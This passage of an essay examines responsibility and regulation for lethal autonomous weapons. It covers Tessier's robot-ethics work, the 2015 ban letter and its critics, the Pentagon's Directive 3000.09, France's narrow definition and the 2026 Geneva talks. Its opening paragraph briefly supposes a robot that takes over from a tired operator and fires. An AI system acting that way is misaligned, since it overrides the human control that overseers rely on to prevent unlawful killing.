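It is hard to see what moral responsibility could mean for the robot here. If a robot breaks the contract, the paper proposes replacing the faulty program or part, as one would with any faulty machine. Unless the blame passes to the people who built or deployed the robot, nobody bears it. The mutual monitoring is more promising, at least if the robot may only prevent a shot. A robot that wrongly blocks fire can get soldiers killed, but one that takes over from a tired operator and fires ends the human control that Chatila and Tessier discuss.

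Tessier would probably put this differently now. In her March 2026 lecture, whose written summary does not mention weapons, she called the phrase "ethical robot" misleading because ethics applies to what people do, not to objects. She described ethics as deliberation, often collective, to find the most just decision in a particular context. In the 2012 paper, she and her two co-authors already held that ethics begins where rules conflict or no rule applies, but they hoped to build some of that reasoning into the robot.

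### Whether operators can remain responsible

By 2018 the robot was no longer a candidate for responsibility, and Tessier's two articles of that year asked about people:

- Who defines the targets and models what they look like?
- Who selects the data that the program uses, and so the data it ignores?
- Who specifies the algorithms?
- How can anyone prove that the algorithms comply with international conventions and the rules of engagement, especially if they can learn?
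- Who answers for violations and misuse?

Ganascia and colleagues phrase the last question as who should be prosecuted, and they call accountability central. Neither article gives a full answer. For a loitering munition, intelligence analysts might compile the target models, a contractor might choose the training images, its engineers might write the software, and a ministry might test it. Many of these people would finish their work years before the strike, without knowing where the weapon would fly.

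But Chatila and Tessier say that operators "remain responsible" for implementation, and operators come at the end of this line. One objection is that they may be blamed for what they could neither foresee nor check, and Tessier's own research supports it. Suppose one of the eight pilots who climbed towards the other aircraft had hit it. An inquiry could have blamed the pilot, who was in charge and had received the training. But when eight out of nine trained people make the same mistake, the main fault is likely to be in the design, and punishing one pilot would do little to stop the next from making it.

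Holding operators responsible still has some merit. They cannot then excuse themselves by saying that the computer decided, and they have a reason to examine a strike more carefully if they expect to answer for it. Chatila and Tessier hold that designers also have a duty, which is to build systems that provide explanations of their behavior. They do not say who is responsible when designers fail in that duty.

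Their two conditions could answer this, although they do not use them this way. An operator who had good, current information, time to think and the power to refuse is fully responsible if she approves an attack on a wounded man. If her screen showed an old or misleading picture, she is less responsible, and the people who designed the display or ordered its use are more responsible. If nobody was controlling the drone in Zaporizhzhia, no operator had any current information, and responsibility lies mainly with whoever programmed the destination, launched the drone or gave the order.

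Under this rule, there would still be cases in which many people each made a small mistake and none did enough wrong to be convicted. The rule would also have to deal with operators who have lost the ability to judge a target. In her lecture, Tessier warned that generative AI can weaken expertise, and she closed with the need to preserve people's capacity to think, judge and act for themselves. She was not talking about targeting, but the concern applies there too, because an operator who has approved a thousand correct identifications in a row has had very little practice at refusing one.

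## Her objections to the call for a ban, and the UN talks

If software cannot judge whether an attack is lawful, and operators may miss its mistakes, one response is to ban the weapons, as the 2015 open letter urged. Its organisers released the letter that July at IJCAI, a leading AI conference, in Buenos Aires. By 2018, more than 3,700 researchers and 20,000 other people had signed it, including Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and Noam Chomsky.

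The letter is four paragraphs long, and its main argument is about an arms race:

- Armies could deploy weapons that select and engage targets without human intervention within years.
- If any major power pushes ahead with AI weapons, a global arms race is "virtually inevitable".
- The weapons need no rare or costly materials, so they will become cheap and common, "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow".
- They will then reach terrorists, dictators and warlords, and they are ideal for assassinations, subduing populations and killing a particular ethnic group.

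The signatories therefore wanted a ban on "offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". They set aside the debate about whether such weapons would cause more or fewer casualties. They also feared that AI weapons would turn the public against AI.

Ganascia and colleagues share the signatories' unease but deny that science supports their conclusion.

### Definitions and dirty wars

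They find the letter's notion of an autonomous weapon obscure, partly because the letter shortens the Pentagon's definition. They also rightly object that it uses "autonomous weapon" and "AI weapon" as synonyms, though using AI to plan a missile's route does not make the missile autonomous.

But the letter is clearer than they acknowledge. It excludes cruise missiles and remotely piloted drones for which humans make all targeting decisions, and the proposed ban covers only offensive weapons beyond meaningful human control. Most of the supervised weapons in the Pentagon's full definition would stay legal, so the shortening matters little to the conclusion. The three authors' example of an existing autonomous weapon, a laser-guided missile, is a poor one, because the Pentagon's directive excludes munitions that an operator guides by laser.

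The terms "offensive" and "meaningful" are still vague, and her general complaint still applies. In July, Tan (2026) wrote in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

Ganascia and colleagues also see no evidence that these weapons would be better than existing drones at assassination or at picking out an ethnic group. They cite the "drone papers", The Intercept's series on American drone killings, to show how hard it is to select human targets systematically. And they doubt that people who wage dirty wars care much about precision.

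The best reply comes from Human Rights Watch, an advocacy group, which points out in its *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2013) that abusive leaders could use such weapons for repression without fearing mutiny, whereas soldiers may refuse to fire on their own people. Precision hardly matters here, since a militia that does not care whom it kills could use recognition software that is wrong half the time, which no law-abiding army could. Still, the letter gives no evidence for its list of crimes, and the crimes differ greatly in how precisely the weapon must identify its target. An assassin has to find one particular person, while a dictator enforcing a curfew may only need a weapon that fires at whatever moves.

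### An arms race in cheap weapons

Ganascia and colleagues think that an arms race is probable if a major power pushes ahead with autonomous weapons, and that these weapons might become as common as Kalashnikovs, but find it implausible that both would happen. They argue that if only major powers can pay for the research, the weapons will be too expensive for poor countries and armed groups. The nuclear arms race, for example, left only a few states with nuclear weapons.

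The Kalashnikov is a counterexample, since the Soviet state developed it for its own army and it then spread around the world. A weapon can be expensive to develop and cheap to copy, especially when the difficult part is software. The three authors nearly concede this when they accept that others might copy some weapons easily once the technology exists, and that civilian firms are ahead of military ones in information technology. They add that major powers would have a strong incentive to stay a step ahead if the weapons became cheap, but this competition would be an arms race in cheap weapons.

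Small drones have since shown that cheap weapons and an arms race can go together. Islamic State was already dropping grenades from shop-bought quadcopters in 2017. Russia and Ukraine have built enormous numbers of piloted drones costing a few hundred dollars each, while racing to defeat each other's jamming. This is only a partial test for autonomous weapons, because people still fly most of these drones. According to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), activists say that drones able to strike independently have appeared in a few conflict zones but have not been widely rolled out.

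### Gunpowder, gas and precaution

The letter repeats a description of autonomous weapons as the third revolution in warfare, after gunpowder and nuclear arms. Ganascia and colleagues object that the first two revolutions increased firepower, whereas anything new about autonomous weapons is their range. This contradicts what they wrote a few pages earlier, that the issue is how the target is designated, by a rule instead of a soldier's aim, and not range. The earlier account is better because pilots already control drones from more than 3,000 kilometres away, so autonomy adds little range. But autonomy lets one person launch more weapons than anyone could aim, which might change war a great deal without increasing firepower.

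Ganascia and colleagues also reject the comparison with chemical and biological weapons. The signatories wrote that most chemists and biologists have no interest in building such weapons and have broadly supported the treaties against them. Ganascia and colleagues answer that German and French chemists developed mustard gas and phosgene during the First World War, and that public horror afterwards, not scientists, brought about the ban. The history is sound, but the signatories claimed only that scientists supported the treaties, not that they started them.

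The letter also mentions blinding laser weapons, a better precedent that the three authors don't discuss. States banned these in 1995, in a protocol to the CCW, before armies had begun using them in battle, so a ban need not wait until a weapon has caused harm. The precedent is limited, though, because targeting software can go into almost any weapon, while a blinding laser has a single function.

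Finally, they ask whether the precautionary principle could justify a ban. Under this principle, a sufficiently terrible threat deserves action even if it is unlikely. They reject the idea, quoting Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen, who say in their 2009 book *Moral Machines* that the principle lacks criteria for when to apply it. Wallach and Allen add that few people would give up fifty years of computing because of 1950s fears of a robot takeover.

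But the passages they quote are about stopping AI research in general. Giving up one class of weapon is a much smaller sacrifice, so it should take less evidence to justify. Precaution also makes most sense where a mistake is hard to reverse, and nobody could recall a weapon that had spread like the Kalashnikov. Ganascia and colleagues do not mention cheating, which may be the strongest practical objection to a ban. A supervised drone and an unsupervised one may differ only in their software, so inspectors would struggle to tell them apart.

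They end by warning that scientists who speak publicly as a community must make sure their knowledge fully supports what they say. Their own article does not meet this standard in its discussion of American policy.

### Was there already a ban?

Ganascia and colleagues write that in 2012 the US Defense Department decided on a ten-year moratorium on developing and using autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. They conclude that there "is a ban" and that states are not racing ahead, so the letter's demand is not new. Their source is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), which the department replaced in January 2023 with a new version under the same title.

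Both versions sort weapons by how the military means to use them, and then state who must approve them:

| Intended use | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous weapons, whose targets or types of target an operator selects | ordinary approval | ordinary approval |
| Supervised weapons defending bases and crewed vehicles from sudden or massed attack, without targeting people | ordinary approval | ordinary approval |
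| Supervised weapons defending uncrewed vehicles, without targeting people | senior review | ordinary approval |
| Non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects, such as electronic attack | ordinary approval | ordinary approval |
| Other autonomous weapons, including those meant to kill people | senior review | senior review |

In a senior review, two under secretaries of defense and one of the country's two highest-ranking officers must approve the weapon before formal development and again before the military fields it. Neither version forbids any of these uses. The semi-autonomous weapons that the three authors thought were under a moratorium do not need the senior review. In the 2012 version, the deputy secretary could also waive the review's requirements, except for the legal review, in cases of "urgent military operational need".

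The ten years probably come from the directive's last section, which set the document itself to expire on 21 November 2022 unless officials reissued it, cancelled it or certified it as current within five years. In its review, however, Human Rights Watch called the directive "in effect a moratorium" of up to ten years, with waivers, and Stop Killer Robots repeated this in *New US policy*. Ganascia and colleagues may have taken this reading from the campaigners, though they cite only the directive.

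Others read the directive differently from the start. Gubrud (2012), in *DoD Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, read it as presuming that the United States would develop and use autonomous weapons under certain guidelines. In 2021 an American colonel working on defences against drones said that the policy required a human in the decision cycle, but CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* says he was "simply wrong".

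Later versions of the directive do not support the claim either. The May 2017 amendments to the department's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012) only updated titles and references. Human Rights Watch (2023) judges that the 2023 version does not radically change the original policy.

The claim that the letter was redundant therefore fails. Even a real American moratorium would have bound only one department of one government, which could have ended it at any time. It would not have covered the CIA, let alone Russia or China. In a 2013 Human Rights Watch statement, Steve Goose warned that the United States might not stick with its policy if other nations began to develop these weapons and no global rules existed. The signatories wanted a rule for everyone. Ganascia and colleagues are right that diplomats had been discussing the subject before the letter appeared, but those talks had not produced a ban.

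Their remark that states were not racing ahead also soon became outdated. *Rapport d’information sur les systèmes d’armes létaux autonomes*, by two members of the French parliament, described a new arms race led by the United States, China and Russia (de Ganay and Gouttefarde, 2020). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command in September to bring together and improve military drone operations, according to *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). Two months later, a Pentagon memo set near-term deadlines for establishing it, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). Creating the command does not suggest restraint, though it also does not prove that American drones choose whom to kill.

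### What Tessier would prohibit

In their September 2018 article, Chatila and Tessier also complain about sensational open letters, but they do not claim that a ban already exists or attack the case for one. They take up the demand for meaningful human control, which Ganascia and colleagues mention only when quoting the letter, and call for a ban on swarms. They conclude that autonomous weapons can help win a war, but that the weapons' psychological effect on the victims is unlikely to win the peace.

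Tessier could consistently sign both articles, because someone can think that the letter was badly argued and still want to prohibit certain weapons. She opposes the letter's reasoning and the kind of precautionary ban it might support. Neither article calls for a treaty, but neither says that every prohibition would be wrong, and the proposal on swarms shows that she accepts at least one.

The two articles conflict over precaution. Chatila and Tessier make a precautionary argument for banning swarms, because unforeseeable behaviour "may occur". In the article with Ganascia and Powers, a possible catastrophe was not enough to justify a ban. Perhaps the difference comes from her co-authors. It could also be defended because a ban on swarms is narrower and so restricts less, but then a narrow ban on weapons that hunt people deserves the same consideration.

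### The campaigners' case

Human Rights Watch had made a better case for a ban three years before the open letter. Its report *Losing Humanity* (2012), written with a Harvard law clinic, argued that fully autonomous weapons would not be consistent with IHL. The two groups wanted a pre-emptive ban on developing, producing and using them. Human Rights Watch then helped found the Stop Killer Robots campaign, and in *The Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) it also warned about police use. *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) extends the case to human rights law, which applies in peacetime too.

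Tessier agrees with much of this. Ganascia and colleagues write that the open letter would have been stronger if it had mentioned how hard it is to formalise discrimination and proportionality. In its 2013 review, Human Rights Watch likewise calls human judgement essential for telling soldiers from civilians. It doubts that testing could ever prove a weapon lawful in all circumstances and warns that fights between robots are inherently unpredictable. Chatila and Tessier give a similar warning about swarms.

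Human Rights Watch argues for banning autonomous weapons because they cannot apply the law. Ganascia and colleagues expected the same difficulty to delay the weapons, so a ban seemed less urgent to them. Human Rights Watch's inference is safer, because armies could deploy the weapons before anyone solves the problem.

The campaigners also do not want to ban every weapon with a targeting computer. The 2013 review exempts defences such as the American Phalanx gun and Israel's Iron Dome, which automatically shoot down incoming missiles or rockets. Ten years later, in a post that Gizmodo's *Human Rights Watch* reproduces, Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch asked for a law to "prohibit and restrict" autonomous weapons. Under such a law, states would forbid some systems and set conditions for others.

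Tessier's function-by-function approach suits rules that differ by function. Navigation would need no new rule. A ship's gun that identifies and engages incoming missiles could be legal if there were limits on where and for how long it operates, and if someone could switch it off. States could forbid drones that identify and engage people without an operator's check. The Pentagon's directive already sorts weapons by target, purpose and supervision, so officials can evidently work with such categories. Tessier has not proposed this scheme, and her questions alone would not settle what states should forbid.

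### France's narrow definition

France has preferred a very narrow definition of LAWS. In their 2020 inquiry, de Ganay and Gouttefarde report that the major military powers, France included, understand autonomy as a robot's capacity to set its own rules and function independently of any other agent. On a six-level scale of automation, the two deputies count only the highest level as LAWS, where the machine itself decides to fire and people can stop it only by destroying it. They conclude that LAWS do not exist and that a preventive ban would be pointless.

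By contrast, they write, most campaigners prefer definitions broad enough to include remotely piloted drones. This claim is unfair to Human Rights Watch, which had said in 2013 that its proposed ban did not cover semi-autonomous systems.

The French definition also leads to two conclusions about the drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia. If nobody could have called it back in flight, it belongs at the highest level. But people had programmed it, so it did not set its own rules, and a treaty that banned only machines that do would permit it.

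Bastien Lachaud, a left-wing member of the inquiry, warned in a note attached to the report that the narrow definition should not distract from serious misuse of less autonomous weapons. He wanted states to agree on precise cases as "red lines".

The inquiry interviewed Ganascia and Chatila but does not list Tessier as a witness. Its report quotes her 2015 chapter, misspelling her name "Teissier", for the idea that autonomy is a continuum. At one end people make every decision, and at the other they delegate many functions to the robot while usually remaining able to intervene. The deputies report that researchers and defence officials recommend examining weapons function by function, and that French doctrine already does so, listing navigation, observation, aiming and the decision to fire separately. This is close to Tessier's approach, but the deputies do not credit her with it, and a single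 quotation is no evidence that she influenced France's position in Geneva.

### The Geneva talks

France brought the subject to the CCW in 2013, and the talks were informal until a group of government experts took over in 2017. The group later agreed on eleven guiding principles, including that IHL applies to these weapons and that humans remain responsible for them. The principles are not a treaty. The CCW decides by consensus, so any one of its 128 member states can block an agreement.

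The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, wanted negotiations on a binding agreement to begin by the end of 2026. The CCW's conference of 16–20 November was the obvious occasion to start them. Before the conference, Travers (2026) wrote in *Regulating ‘Killer Robots’* that states would discuss what could form the basis of a future agreement. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed opening negotiations.

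The UN conference ran over into Saturday 21 November, and according to ABC News the states agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, reports that diplomats could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding ban. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, attributes this to Russia. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) names both Russia and the United States as opponents of a stronger text, and says the deal leaves open whether any future measures would be binding. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the deal a "significant achievement", while Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate".

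Tessier's approach could supply some better definitions, which might make the next two years of talks more productive. But an inability to describe the weapons is not why the seven states failed. ABC News reports that Russia and the United States want more freedom to develop them, and a more exact list of functions gives neither country a reason to accept limits.

Supporters of a treaty could leave the CCW and negotiate among themselves, as states did when they banned anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. De Ganay and Gouttefarde advised against this in 2020 because the great military powers would stay out. Staying in the CCW keeps those powers in the talks but lets any of them block a treaty again in 2028.
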